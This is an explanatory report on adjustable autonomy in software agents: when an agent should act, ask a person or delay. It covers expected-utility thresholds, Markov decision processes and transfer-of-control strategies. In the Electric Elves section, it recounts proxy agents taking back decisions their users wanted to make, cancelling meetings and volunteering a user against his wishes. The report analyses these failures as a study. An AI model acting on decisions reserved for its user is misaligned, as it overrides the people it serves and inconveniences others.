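# Adjustable autonomy and transfer of control in teams of software agents

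## What it means for an agent to adjust its autonomy

Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change how much it decides itself and how much it leaves to others while it is running. In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and acts in them to reach goals its designers or users gave it. Researchers took up the subject in the late 1990s, as such systems began to work alongside people who often had information the systems lacked. The central question is when an agent should hand a decision to a person rather than go ahead alone.

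Suppose a meeting is due to start at ten, and five of the six colleagues are gathering in the room. The software agent that manages the sixth colleague's calendar has no reliable information on whether she is coming. It could tell the others that she is on her way or that she is not, send a question to her phone, or delay the meeting by fifteen minutes. She knows the answer, but she may be driving or on another call.

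*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) uses a case very like this one to define the problem. The agent is a proxy, which acts for one person in dealings with everyone else. The six colleagues and their proxies form a team, a group that works cooperatively on a joint activity, here the meeting. Each member has a role in that activity, and the proxy's role is to ensure that its user arrives at the scheduled time. A coordination constraint is a condition that links team members' roles, such as everyone arriving at the same time. Other constraints fix the order in which members act or limit their total spending, so that one member's overspending breaks the constraint unless the others spend less.

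Scerri and colleagues write a problem of this kind as ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩, where A is the agent, α is the joint activity, ρ is the agent's role, ≍ is the set of coordination constraints, d is a decision, and E is the set of people and agents able to make that decision. E normally includes the proxy itself and might also include somebody outside the team, such as an assistant down the corridor who saw the missing colleague leave.

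A transfer of control gives another person or agent the authority to make a particular decision, or takes that authority back. The agent may transfer control of a decision d to anyone in E, as often and for as long as it chooses. It may also ask the team to change the constraint, for example by starting later. The response may be late or wrong, and if the agent asked by email, it may be unable to tell whether the recipient has read the question.

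### Three aims that pull apart

The missing colleague is usually the best judge of whether she will make it to the meeting. If the proxy guesses and wrongly announces that she is not coming, five people may go back to their desks a minute before she arrives. Asking her therefore tends to lead to a better decision.

But questions interrupt the user, and a proxy that asks about everything saves her no work. Sometimes she cannot answer at all. Scerri and colleagues credit earlier research with several ways of balancing good decisions against few interruptions. A meeting with colleagues adds a third aim, keeping the team coordinated. While the question sits unread on her phone, five people wait, and the time they lose does not depend on how much she minds being interrupted. The proxy could announce its best guess at once, but that brings back the risk of a bad decision. It could also postpone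 the meeting, which eases the pressure but makes each of the five rearrange the rest of the morning.

Expected utility is a common scale for such losses. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the proxy estimates a 70% chance that she is coming. A correct announcement is worth 10 to the team, a false one −20, and interrupting her −3.

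- Announce that she is coming: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Ask her, then announce what she answers: 10 − 3 = 7

Asking is much the better choice here. If the proxy were 95% sure, announcing would be worth 8.5, and it should announce without asking her. But the second line assumes that she replies at once. Each minute without a reply reduces the 7, and the proxy can't know in advance how long she will take. The value of asking therefore depends on what the proxy does if she doesn't reply, so it has to plan beyond a single choice.

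A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem using states, actions, probabilities and rewards. A state is a snapshot of the situation, for example that it is five minutes to ten, the user is across town, and the agent has sent a question but received no reply. For each action in each state, the model lists the states that may follow, how likely each one is, and what the agent gains or loses. From these, a computer can work out a policy, which is a table that gives the best action in each state. The best policy can look timid. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz describe a simulated robot on a grid of 17 by 17 cells, which gains 2 for reaching the far corner and loses 1 whenever it moves toward a wall. If the robot goes the way it intends only 40% of the time, and later rewards count for less than early ones, the best policy near the start keeps steering it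 back to one cell, because the passages ahead are narrow and the likely collisions outweigh the distant reward. Scerri and colleagues chose MDPs for the meeting problem because they put losses, benefits and uncertainty into one calculation and compare whole sequences of actions, such as asking, waiting a while and then postponing.

### Fixed levels of automation

Engineers also describe how much a machine does alone by assigning it a level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They argue that the choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. Goodrich and colleagues interpret Sheridan's levels as assuming that the machine is competent and describing its relationship with the operator: who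 starts a behaviour, who ends it, and who may step in.

A designer normally decides once how much autonomy a system will have. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, describe the usual result as a system that the user must run either automatically or by hand. An adjustable system has many levels of autonomy and can move among them while it operates. A person, another system or the system itself may make the adjustment. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a clothes dryer with a moisture sensor. Left alone, the dryer adapts the heat to the laundry, but its owner can set a fixed heat and so take over that part of the control.

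Dorais and colleagues give four measures of an agent's level of autonomy and illustrate them with a planetary rover. A rover needs more autonomy to carry out the command "find evidence of stratification in a rock" than to drive ten metres straight ahead. It has more autonomy if it runs both its wheels and its scientific instruments than if it runs only one of them, more if it can override a command that would damage it, and more if it can work unattended for a year than for a day. A rover can rank high on one measure and low on another. If an astronaut takes over the camera while the rover goes on driving itself, no single number describes how autonomous the rover is.

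Scerri and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering one decision at a time and asking who currently has the authority to make it. The proxy in the meeting case might decide about lunch on its own but ask before deciding about attendance. A scale of levels can still describe the settings an adjustable system moves among. Such a system differs from a fixed design in who picks the setting and when.

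### Mixed-initiative interaction

Mixed-initiative interaction is more closely related to adjustable autonomy. In her introduction to the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Marti Hearst describes it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best, when it is most useful. One of her examples is a statistics program that suggests what to look at next in a dataset and also takes direction from the user.

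Scerri and colleagues distinguish adjustable autonomy from mixed initiative by whether the person can be counted on to respond. They argue that researchers on mixed initiative assume a person who is always available, often with little time pressure and no colleagues waiting, and so have no need to estimate the chance of an answer. This seems a fair description of the typical case, but it is too narrow as a definition, because some mixed-initiative programs allow for a user who doesn't respond. The best-known program of the kind is LookOut, a scheduling assistant from Microsoft Research, which Horvitz describes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut reads an email as the user opens it and estimates the probability that she wants to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, and on the costs and benefits of acting, it does nothing, asks her, or opens the calendar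 with a draft appointment. If it asks and she is busy, it waits for a time, makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. The length of the wait depends on how likely she is to want the service.

Horvitz did plan for a user who doesn't answer, in which case LookOut withdraws. LookOut doesn't need another way to get the decision made, because nobody else depends on the answer and the user can enter the appointment herself. In the meeting case, the same withdrawal would leave five people in a room with no news.

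The labels overlap in practice too. Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, call their control system both mixed-initiative and adjustable. If a person takes on a step and fails to do it in time, the system may remind her, override her if the engineers have authorized that in advance, or change to another plan. It is safer to judge a system by what it does when a person fails to respond than by the name its builders gave it.

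### Where the research came from

The problem arose in several fields at about the same time. AAAI, an association of artificial intelligence researchers, held a symposium at Stanford in March 1999. Its proceedings, *Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, list twenty-five papers, on subjects including refineries, manufacturing cells, space telescope operations, remote driving and route advice for motorists.

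Space missions needed adjustable autonomy because of distance and a shortage of people. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, which is too slow for anyone on Earth to steer a rover through a long mission. Astronauts on Mars could steer it, but they would have little time. The mission timeline reproduced by Dorais and colleagues gives each crew member one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair, over 600 days on the surface. Space shuttle flights of the period kept dozens of people monitoring systems around the clock. In a 90-day test with four people living in a closed facility at the Johnson Space Center, maintenance and repair alone took roughly an hour and a half each day, even though engineers were on call outside and the facility had only a small part of the equipment that a Mars base would need.

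Those figures make a strong case for automation. Dorais and colleagues still saw a role for humans, because a rover that can cope with every rare situation is expensive to design and may need more computing power than it can carry. A rover that calls on a human for help is simpler to build. Schreckenghost, in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, mentions that another motive for automating space systems was that there were fewer operations staff to run them.

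Refineries had operators on hand at all hours, but a major fault can set off hundreds of alarms within seconds, more than anyone can read. Musliner and Krebsbach estimate that such abnormal situations cost the petrochemical industry at least $20 billion a year, and they cite a 1989 plant explosion that cost $1.6 billion. Their system, AEGIS, which they were developing at Honeywell, breaks each emergency procedure into steps and records who is responsible for each one. Operators can take over a step during the emergency itself. AEGIS carries out a step only if it is both responsible for it and authorized to do it. If it lacks authorization, it displays an "OK?" icon and waits for approval. The early prototype had handled some air supply failures in a training simulator, but its builders said it had less knowledge than a rookie operator.

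Researchers on teleoperation, the control of robots from a distance, came to adjustable autonomy through the problem of the operator's divided attention. Scerri and colleagues discuss a 2001 experiment in which Goodrich and three co-workers compared four control systems that gave the robot different amounts of autonomy, and measured performance as the operator increasingly neglected the robot. Neglect reduced performance less when the robot had more autonomy. In 2002, Fong, Thorpe and Baur reversed the usual relationship by having the robot ask the human for help with perception or reasoning it could not manage itself. They had not yet dealt with cases where the human is unavailable when the robot asks.

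Office software errors, such as a wrong calendar entry, are less dangerous than errors in running a plant, and a program like LookOut served one user at one screen. Scerri and colleagues saw most earlier work on adjustable autonomy as similarly limited to one agent and one person, isolated from everyone else. The Electric Elves, office assistants that ran at the University of Southern California in 2000, gave each member of a research group a proxy. The proxies made arrangements with one another, so one person's failure to respond could delay everyone else.

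## Rules that choose once between asking and acting

A one-shot rule chooses once between acting and asking, with no plan for what to do if nobody answers. Scerri and colleagues identify four such rules in the research that preceded the Electric Elves. Depending on the rule, an agent hands over a decision when it lacks the ability to make it, when it is too uncertain, when an error could do serious harm, or when asking has the higher expected utility. Expected utility is a broader measure than the other three criteria, which are each a single feature of the situation, and Horvitz worked out how to apply it in LookOut.

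### Lack of ability

*TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes a program of the same name that helps a manager route trains between North American cities. The manager talks or types to it in English. The researchers deliberately limited the program to stretches of fewer than four hops and had it choose a path at random so that it would need the manager's help, although a program that found every route by itself would have been easy to build. When one manager wanted to send a train from Atlanta to Syracuse, the program asked for a route. The manager suggested Charleston and Pittsburgh, the program drew the route and warned of construction delays at Cincinnati, and the manager chose a different route.

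Sixteen students tried the program after watching a two-minute training video, and 73 of their 80 sessions produced a successful plan. Asking a human can clearly make up for a known gap in a program's ability. But the manager was always sitting in front of the program, and the researchers knew exactly where its ability ended because they had set the limit themselves. Scerri and colleagues inferred a general rule for transferring control from this work, though the researchers had not proposed one.

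The rule works best when the agent lacks a particular fact. Dorais and colleagues describe software that controlled the flow of gases in a closed life-support test for 73 days and asked the engineers for laboratory results its sensors could not supply. The proxy in the meeting case, by contrast, can always announce that its user is coming, but the announcement may be wrong. A rule about ability doesn't specify how much risk of error the proxy should accept.

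### Uncertainty and harm

In *The effects of uncertainty on plan success in a simulated maintenance robot domain* (2000), Gunderson and Martin studied uncertainty in a robot's plans. Scerri and colleagues credit them with a rule, published a year earlier, that an agent must give up control whenever its uncertainty is high. The rule is easy to apply because the agent needs only an estimate of its own confidence.

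A rule based only on the agent's uncertainty ignores what is at stake. Suppose two proxies are each 80% sure of what their users want, and one is about to order a sandwich while the other is about to cancel a job interview. Their uncertainty is the same, but only cancelling the interview justifies interrupting the user. The rule also ignores whether the human knows any more than the agent. A rover that can't tell whether a slope is safe gains little from asking an operator who sees the same blurred picture.

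These gaps matter less when a person is already at the controls, because the machine does not have to find her, interrupt her or wait for a reply. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) used the machine's uncertainty to set how much of a task it performed while a human shared control. The operator could feel the machine's confidence through the force of the controls. In a peg-in-hole test, the system tolerated errors more than five times as large.

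The harm rule requires an agent to transfer control if its own mistake could cause significant harm. Scerri and colleagues attribute it to Dorais and colleagues, whose closest example is a rover that drives itself over easy ground but may need a crew member on treacherous terrain. In other cases, Dorais and colleagues instead want the software to guard against human mistakes, by preventing a crew member who is driving the rover from overturning it or draining the batteries it needs for communication.

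They also describe a simulated arrival at Saturn in which the main engine overheats just as the spacecraft begins to slow down. A mistake could lose the mission, so under the harm rule the software would ask Earth for instructions, but Earth is too far away for a reply to arrive in time. The software instead shuts down the engine at once, prepares a new plan and uses a backup engine that it had made ready in case of trouble. The harm rule accounts for the damage from a wrong decision but not from a late one, and it ignores how likely the mistake is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 0.1, which may be less than the loss from asking.

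### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

Horvitz puts the probability of an error and the size of the loss into one comparison. Let p be the probability that the user has a particular goal, such as scheduling an appointment, given what the program has observed. The program can act or not, and the user either has the goal or doesn't. Each of the four combinations has a utility u:

- Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
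- Expected utility of not acting = p × u(don't act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, no goal)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*, above which the program should act. To find it, let b be what the user gains from action when she has the goal, and c what she loses from action when she doesn't, both compared with no action. Acting is better when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which gives

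p* = c / (b + c)

If a needless action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 50% sure that the action is wanted. If a needless action does nine times as much harm, that threshold rises to 90%.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window annoys the user more when she is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold falls when her screen is larger, because the window covers less of her work, and when she is in a hurry, because she then loses more if the program fails to help.

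Asking adds a third line to the graph. A question usually bothers the user less than an action she didn't want, but it is worth less to her than an action she did want. The line for asking is therefore higher than the line for acting when p is near 0, and lower when p is near 1. If asking is best for some values of p in between, one threshold separates doing nothing from asking, and another separates asking from acting.

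Horvitz first trained LookOut to estimate p using about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It continues to learn by recording whether the user turns to her calendar soon after reading a message. LookOut comes with default utilities, but users can enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also recorded how long several people read a message before they called up the service. The time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut uses this curve to delay its offers until the user is likely to be ready. If it can't find an exact date in the message, it shows the user the relevant week instead of guessing a day. Errors do less harm when the answer is less specific, so acting is justified at a lower p.

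Horvitz gives no figures for how often LookOut made the right choice, so his paper is stronger as an argument about how to choose than as evidence that the program chose well. Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, presents the paper in lecture slides as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Acting is worth 10 if the user has the goal and −10 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 7 if she has the goal, since she gets what she wants after a small interruption, and −1 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected utilities are:

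- Act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Ask: 7p − (1 − p) = 8p − 1
- Do nothing: 0

Asking beats doing nothing when 8p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.125. Acting beats asking when 20p − 10 > 8p − 1, or p > 0.75. The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.75, and act above 0.75.

The thresholds depend heavily on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for a needless action is 100 instead of 10, the agent should keep asking until it is about 97% sure. If the penalty is only 1, the same as for a needless question, the agent should never ask and should act whenever p is above about 0.09. An agent that considered only its own uncertainty would behave the same in all three cases.

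### When the answer may not come

The calculation so far assumes that the user replies. LookOut withdraws if she stays silent, but Horvitz's equations have no term for how likely she is to answer.

Horvitz did include the loss from delay in related work on email alerts. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013; first published in 1999) compare the loss from interrupting someone with the loss from her reading a message later. Suppose, in an example invented here, that a message has a 30% chance of being urgent. The user loses 2 units for each minute an urgent message goes unread, and nothing for any other message. The average loss is 0.6 units a minute. If she would otherwise check her email in 20 minutes, an immediate alert saves 12 units on average, and the program should send it if the loss from interrupting her is smaller.

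To apply the rule, a program must judge urgency. One of the three researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and the scores correlated at 0.9 with the program's estimates, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but the test used one person's email, and the researcher who scored it had helped build the program. Horvitz and colleagues recognised that reading a message late could mean missing a meeting, but their calculation ends when the user reads the message and has no separate term for colleagues waiting for her reply.

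Now suppose that the user in the worked example answers only half the time, and that each unanswered question costs the team 4 and achieves nothing. The expected utility of asking becomes

0.5 × (8p − 1) + 0.5 × (−4) = 4p − 2.5

The value of asking is greater than 0 only when p is above 0.625, and greater than the value of acting only when p is below about 0.47. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The agent does nothing when p is below 0.5 and acts when p is above it.

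| p | Do nothing | Act | Ask, always answered | Ask, answered half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −8 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

At p = 0.6 the agent used to ask and now acts, although it has no new information about the user. Four out of ten of its actions at this level of confidence will be unwanted, and the expected result falls from 3.8 to 2. At p = 0.4 it used to ask and now does nothing, which Scerri and colleagues also count as an autonomous decision. The agent now makes every decision alone, and for every p between 0.125 and 0.75 the expected result is worse than when it could rely on the user to answer. Its autonomy has increased because asking the user has become less valuable, while its competence is unchanged.

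This result depends on the loss to the team when a question goes unanswered. Without that loss, the agent would still ask whenever p was between 0.125 and about 0.59. LookOut is roughly in this situation, since it has one user and nobody else is waiting. With a loss of 4, the user must answer more than four questions in seven (about 57%) for asking to be worthwhile at any value of p. If she answers 80%, the agent should ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.62.

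Scerri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding a wait cost, the team's loss while a decision remains unmade, to Horvitz's comparison. The best option changes as this loss grows faster. In the policies they computed for the Electric Elves, the proxy asked less often as the user's average response time increased, and it decided everything itself when replies were slow enough. These results are calculated from a model, but they show the same effect with many more states and actions than the worked example.

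Acting at p = 0.6 is the best option in the example partly because the rule allows so few others. An agent could instead ask, wait a few minutes, and then either take the decision back or arrange for more time. It would have to plan that sequence before asking, because waiting for a fixed time and then guessing led to serious errors in the Electric Elves.

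## The Electric Elves and their costly errors

The builders of the Electric Elves named every proxy Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used the proxies. If a user was running late for a meeting, her Friday could reschedule it and inform the other proxies. It could also offer her as a speaker when a presentation slot was open, order her meals and post her location on a web page. Several of the builders also used the system and suffered from its mistakes.

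The first version of Friday learned from its user's earlier answers which decisions to make alone and which to leave to the user. Its errors led the builders to adopt Markov decision processes.

### How the proxies worked as a team

To find its user, Friday read her calendar, checked whether her workstation was idle, and could receive her position from a GPS unit attached to a Palm VII, a wireless handheld organiser. It could send her a question on the Palm, on a mobile phone that used WAP (an early standard for viewing web pages on phones), or in a dialog box on her workstation. Even so, it often could not determine where she was or what she intended. An idle workstation could mean that she was walking to the meeting or that she had gone home.

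The proxies coordinated with one another through STEAM, a general model of teamwork. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, started from the problem that team members often have different or incomplete information and can fail in their duties without warning. Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, describe three sets of STEAM rules:

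- Coherence rules require members to communicate so that they start and end a shared activity together.
- Repair rules have another member take over when someone fails in a critical role.
- Communication rules weigh the cost of a message against its benefit, so that the team doesn't send too many.

In the office, the shared activity was usually a meeting. If a user was going to be late, these rules had her Friday notify the other Fridays, which then told their users. If she was supposed to lead the discussion, the proxies tried to find someone with similar abilities to replace her.

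The rules are not specific to meetings. The same researchers used them to rehearse the evacuation of civilians with eight simulated helicopters and three other programs, including a route planner. If the route planner took longer than usual, the proxies in that rehearsal weighed the benefit of a better route against the time lost by waiting, and could carry on without it. The first version of Friday made no such comparison when a human was slow to answer, although it came from the same group and used the same teamwork model.

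When the team needed someone for a role, such as presenter at the research meeting, the proxies held an auction. Each Friday could bid on its user's behalf and indicate whether she was able and willing to do the job. In one auction that Scerri and colleagues reproduce, a researcher's Friday indicated that he was able but unwilling to present, and the role went to Scerri, whose proxy had bid highest. Users could watch the auction on screen and intervene.

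### Four decisions

Friday had to choose whether to act on its own or ask its user in four kinds of decision: whether the user would attend a meeting on time, whether to close an auction, whether the user was willing to take on an open role, and whether to order lunch and what to order.

Attendance was the most frequent and the hardest of these decisions. It is the problem of the missing colleague from the beginning of this report, except that Friday could also choose how long to delay the meeting, or cancel it.

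In an auction, either a software auctioneer or the team's human leader could choose the presenter. Bids could arrive over several days, and some people never bid at all. If the auctioneer closed the auction early, it might miss a better candidate, but if it waited, the presenter had less time to prepare. The leader could also spot problems that no individual bid would reveal, such as the same person presenting every week. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) gives a similar example in which two junior researchers volunteer for a demonstration and get the job, but the head of department wants someone more senior. The team's decision is poor even though neither volunteer has done anything wrong. Postponing the research meeting would have allowed more time for a better choice, but the builders thought it would do more harm than good.

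Deciding whether to volunteer a user for a talk was much like deciding about attendance. Friday might have evidence that she could give the talk but none about whether she wanted to. The builders used a simpler method for lunch orders.

### Two decision trees and a time-out

The builders first followed the approach of CAP, a successful meeting-scheduling assistant that Mitchell and four co-workers had described in 1994. Like CAP, Friday learned its user's preferences with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a situation, where each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. In a hypothetical tree, the first question might be whether the user is more than ten minutes away and the second whether more than three people are attending. If both answers are yes, the conclusion is that the meeting should start late. C4.5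 chooses the questions by finding the attributes that best separate examples with different outcomes.

Friday learned two trees, which can be called the action tree and the permission tree. The training went as follows:

1. Friday noticed a problem, for example that its user was going to be late for a meeting. It recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation, including the time and place of the meeting, the number of people attending, the rank of the most senior one, and the user's current location.
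2. A dialog box explained the problem and offered several responses, such as delaying the meeting by five minutes, cancelling it, or announcing that the user would not attend. The user picked one.
3. A check-box in the same window let her indicate whether Friday should ask for confirmation in situations like this one.
4. C4.5 built the action tree from the responses she had picked and the permission tree from her answers about confirmation.

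When the next problem came up, Friday consulted the permission tree. If the tree indicated that the user would let Friday decide, the agent carried out the response that the action tree recommended. Otherwise, it asked her.

In March 2000, Scerri and colleagues reported a two-week trial of this design with five people and their real meetings. They gave results for two of the more experienced users. The first user's proxy handled 20 meetings and made no errors after the tenth, and this user ended up giving it full autonomy. The second user's proxy handled ten meetings and kept making errors, apparently because this user chose a different response for almost every meeting. This user ended up giving the proxy no autonomy.

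The builders thought these early results were promising, but they soon ran into a serious problem. When the permission tree indicated that Friday should ask the user, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely for an answer. The other people arrived at the meeting and waited without hearing anything. Friday was following a one-shot rule like those described in the last section, except that it had learned the rule from the user's answers instead of calculating it from utilities.

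The builders then added a five-minute time-out. If the user didn't respond in that time, Friday took the decision back and acted by itself. This improved performance because the other attendees at least received an answer. But the limit was the same regardless of how many people were waiting or how serious a wrong decision would be.

### The errors and the evidence for them

Once the system was running around the clock, it failed badly in several cases. Scerri and colleagues list four:

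- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

The builders reported these errors in the paper that proposed a replacement for the decision trees. Two of them were the users affected, so they had good access to the facts, but they also had a reason to choose striking examples. They don't compare the four errors with the number of decisions the trees got right, so we can't tell from the list how often Friday failed. The list is better evidence of how Friday could fail, because each error follows quite directly from the design.

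Some of the builders later wrote a retrospective, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008). A paper with the same title is in AAAI's *What Went Wrong and Why*, the proceedings of a 2006 symposium on lessons from AI projects. The builders' accounts roughly agree on how long they used the system. In 2002 they wrote that they had used it for more than six months, and in 2008 they gave the period as June to December 2000, with about a dozen proxies.

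The accounts differ more in how they present adjustable autonomy. In the 2002 account, it was fundamental to making the system work in a real organisation, and the four errors were the case for a new method. According to *Electric Elves*, the project was originally about coordination among software agents, and adjustable autonomy was one of several issues that came up unexpectedly, along with privacy and social norms. That may be true of the project's first plans, but the builders had tested both decision trees by March 2000, so they knew before the June launch that Friday would need to adjust its autonomy. They seem not to have expected their first method to do it so badly.

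The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, lists the case as Incident 44, "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms", with the 2008 article as its only report. The title fits the nuisance of 50 delays but poorly describes the two wrong cancellations, which came from the way Friday made decisions.

The office assistants had a sister system, the Travel Elves, which monitored trips and which the project eventually deployed at DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) discusses what went wrong with that system. Those problems are separate from the four errors here.

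### Four causes

Scerri and colleagues blame over-generalisation for the cancelled meeting with the director and, in part, for the unwanted presentation. A decision tree over-generalises when it extends a pattern from a few examples to cases where the pattern doesn't hold. In a hypothetical case, a user has cancelled three meetings, all late in the afternoon and with one other person. C4.5 might learn a rule that she always cancels such meetings, and Friday would then cancel a late meeting with her director. The tree's attributes included the rank of the most senior person attending, so it could learn to make an exception for the director, but only from examples in which she kept a meeting with somebody important.

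The time-out forced Friday to act in two of the four cases, the cancelled research meeting and the unwanted presentation. It was flawed because it gave Friday control of decisions that the user had wanted to make herself. Friday asked a question only when the permission tree indicated that she wanted to decide, but if she did not answer within five minutes, Friday decided anyway. The second user in the March trial had given the proxy no autonomy at all because its guesses were poor. With a time-out, the proxy would have acted on another guess whenever this user failed to answer a question.

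Friday had to give some answer once people were waiting, but the answer didn't have to be final. When Pynadath failed to respond, Friday could have briefly postponed the research meeting. Scerri and colleagues recommend less disruptive actions like this in both cases, to give the user more time to reply.

Another cause was that Friday ignored how much harm its errors would do. C4.5 in its usual form is designed to predict correctly as often as possible, so wrongly delaying a chat by five minutes counts the same as wrongly cancelling a meeting with the division director. Friday also learned only from its own user. The colleagues who had to change their plans never filled in a dialog box, so the harm to them affected the trees only if the user happened to consider it. This is why Friday could delay a meeting almost 50 times while correctly following a rule it had learned, since each delay suited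 a user who was running late, even though it inconvenienced everyone else.

Including those costs would not have been enough to prevent the repeated delays, because Friday also failed to plan ahead. Suppose that every change to the schedule costs the team 1, that each minute of delay costs another 0.1, and that cancelling the meeting costs 20. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

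- One delay of five minutes: 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5
- Fifty delays of five minutes: 50 × 1.5 = 75
- One delay of 250 minutes: 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 26
- Cancelling at once: 20

An agent that knows all these losses but considers only its next action will choose the five-minute delay, since 1.5 is far less than 20 or 26. Five minutes later the comparison is the same, so it makes the same choice. By the fourteenth delay the team has lost 21, which is more than if the agent had cancelled the meeting at the start. To avoid this, the agent has to estimate how likely the user is to still be missing in five minutes and work out what it would do then.

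### Would more training data have helped?

Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might in theory have learned to balance costs, deal with uncertainty and handle all the special cases. They argue that it would have needed a very large amount of training data, but they don't estimate how much. The March trial allows a rough check.

In the trial, the first user gave the proxy full autonomy after it got its last ten meetings right, but this was weak evidence that it was reliable. A proxy that is wrong one time in ten still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰). This user had about ten meetings a week that needed a decision, so such a proxy would make about one wrong decision every week.

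Rare meetings are harder to learn. If one meeting in 50 is with somebody like the division director, the chance that 20 training examples include no such meeting is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. Friday would need about 150 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 250 to see five on average. At ten examples a week, collecting 250 would take 25 weeks, which is most of the time the system was in use. The second user's proxy collected examples half as fast and would have needed almost a year. A tree might also need more than five examples to learn the exception reliably.

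Friday learned by asking its user what she preferred, so it had to interrupt her 250 times to collect 250 examples. Sparing her such interruptions was one of the main reasons for having a proxy. The builders' claim therefore looks right for errors caused by over-generalisation. More data would probably have helped, but collecting it would have been slow and disruptive.

For the other causes, the claim overstates what the decision trees could learn, because more examples can't make up for missing information. The attributes that the builders mention don't include a count of earlier delays. Without one, the tree has to recommend the same action the fiftieth time as the first if nothing else has changed. The second user's choices may have been hard to predict for a similar reason. If they depended on something that Friday didn't record, such as how the day's work was going, the proxy would have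 kept making errors however many meetings it observed.

The training examples also included few cases in which the user didn't answer, which is when the time-out mattered. Friday learned a user's preferences from her answers to its questions, so it got few examples from times when she was driving or giving a talk, although those were the times it most often had to manage without her. Unless she later recorded what she would have wanted, a longer training period would mostly have added cases in which she was free to reply.

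More data could also have made the permission tree better at recognising decisions that the user wanted to make herself. Friday would then have asked her about the right decisions more often, but it would still have made them itself if she didn't answer within five minutes. The builders could have prevented both wrong cancellations without any training data, by forbidding Friday to cancel a meeting without its user's consent. But Friday would still have needed an alternative to waiting when she didn't answer and her colleagues were already in the meeting room.

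## Strategies that pass control back and forth

After the decision trees failed, Scerri and colleagues replaced Friday's single choice between acting and asking with a plan for what to do as time passes without an answer. This plan, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, is a sequence of steps that each transfer control of the decision or change the team's coordination. The agent takes each step only if nobody has made the decision by then. For example, Friday might ask its user whether she is coming to a 10:00 meeting, postpone the meeting if she hasn't replied by 10:05, and decide by itself if she still hasn't replied by 10:30.

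The hard part is choosing the steps and their timing. Scerri and colleagues built a mathematical model that gives the expected utility of any strategy for transferring control, so an agent can compare strategies.

### The problem and the notation

The model applies to any problem of the form ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩, given at the beginning of this report. Two of Friday's decisions fit this form as follows.

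| Part of the problem | Attending a meeting | Choosing a presenter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (A) | The user's Friday | The auctioneer agent |
| Joint activity (α) | The meeting | The group's research meeting |
| Role (ρ) | Ensure that the user arrives at the scheduled time | Run the auction |
| Constraints (≍) | Everyone arrives at the same time | A capable, willing presenter has enough time to prepare |
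| Decision (d) | Will the user attend on time? | Close the auction now, or wait for more bids? |
| Possible deciders (E) | The user and Friday | The team leader and the auctioneer agent |

In both cases the agent must choose the actions with the highest expected utility for the whole team.

A strategy is written as a string of letters. H gives control to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D is a coordination change, usually a delay. A number in brackets limits how long the human or agent has control. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits five minutes and then decides by itself, which is what Friday did once it had a time-out. The earlier version of Friday, which waited indefinitely, followed the strategy H whenever it asked. A one-shot rule allows only two strategies, A and H.

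The agent can also go first, as in the strategy ADAH. It tries to make the decision but may be too busy with other computations. If so, it delays the activity, tries again, and finally asks the human. A strategy must begin by giving somebody control, but the steps can otherwise come in any order. With one human, one agent and one kind of delay, there are 80 sequences of up to four steps, and the agent also has to choose the time of each step. Scerri and colleagues leave out strategies that ask several people at once, which they didn't need for the office.

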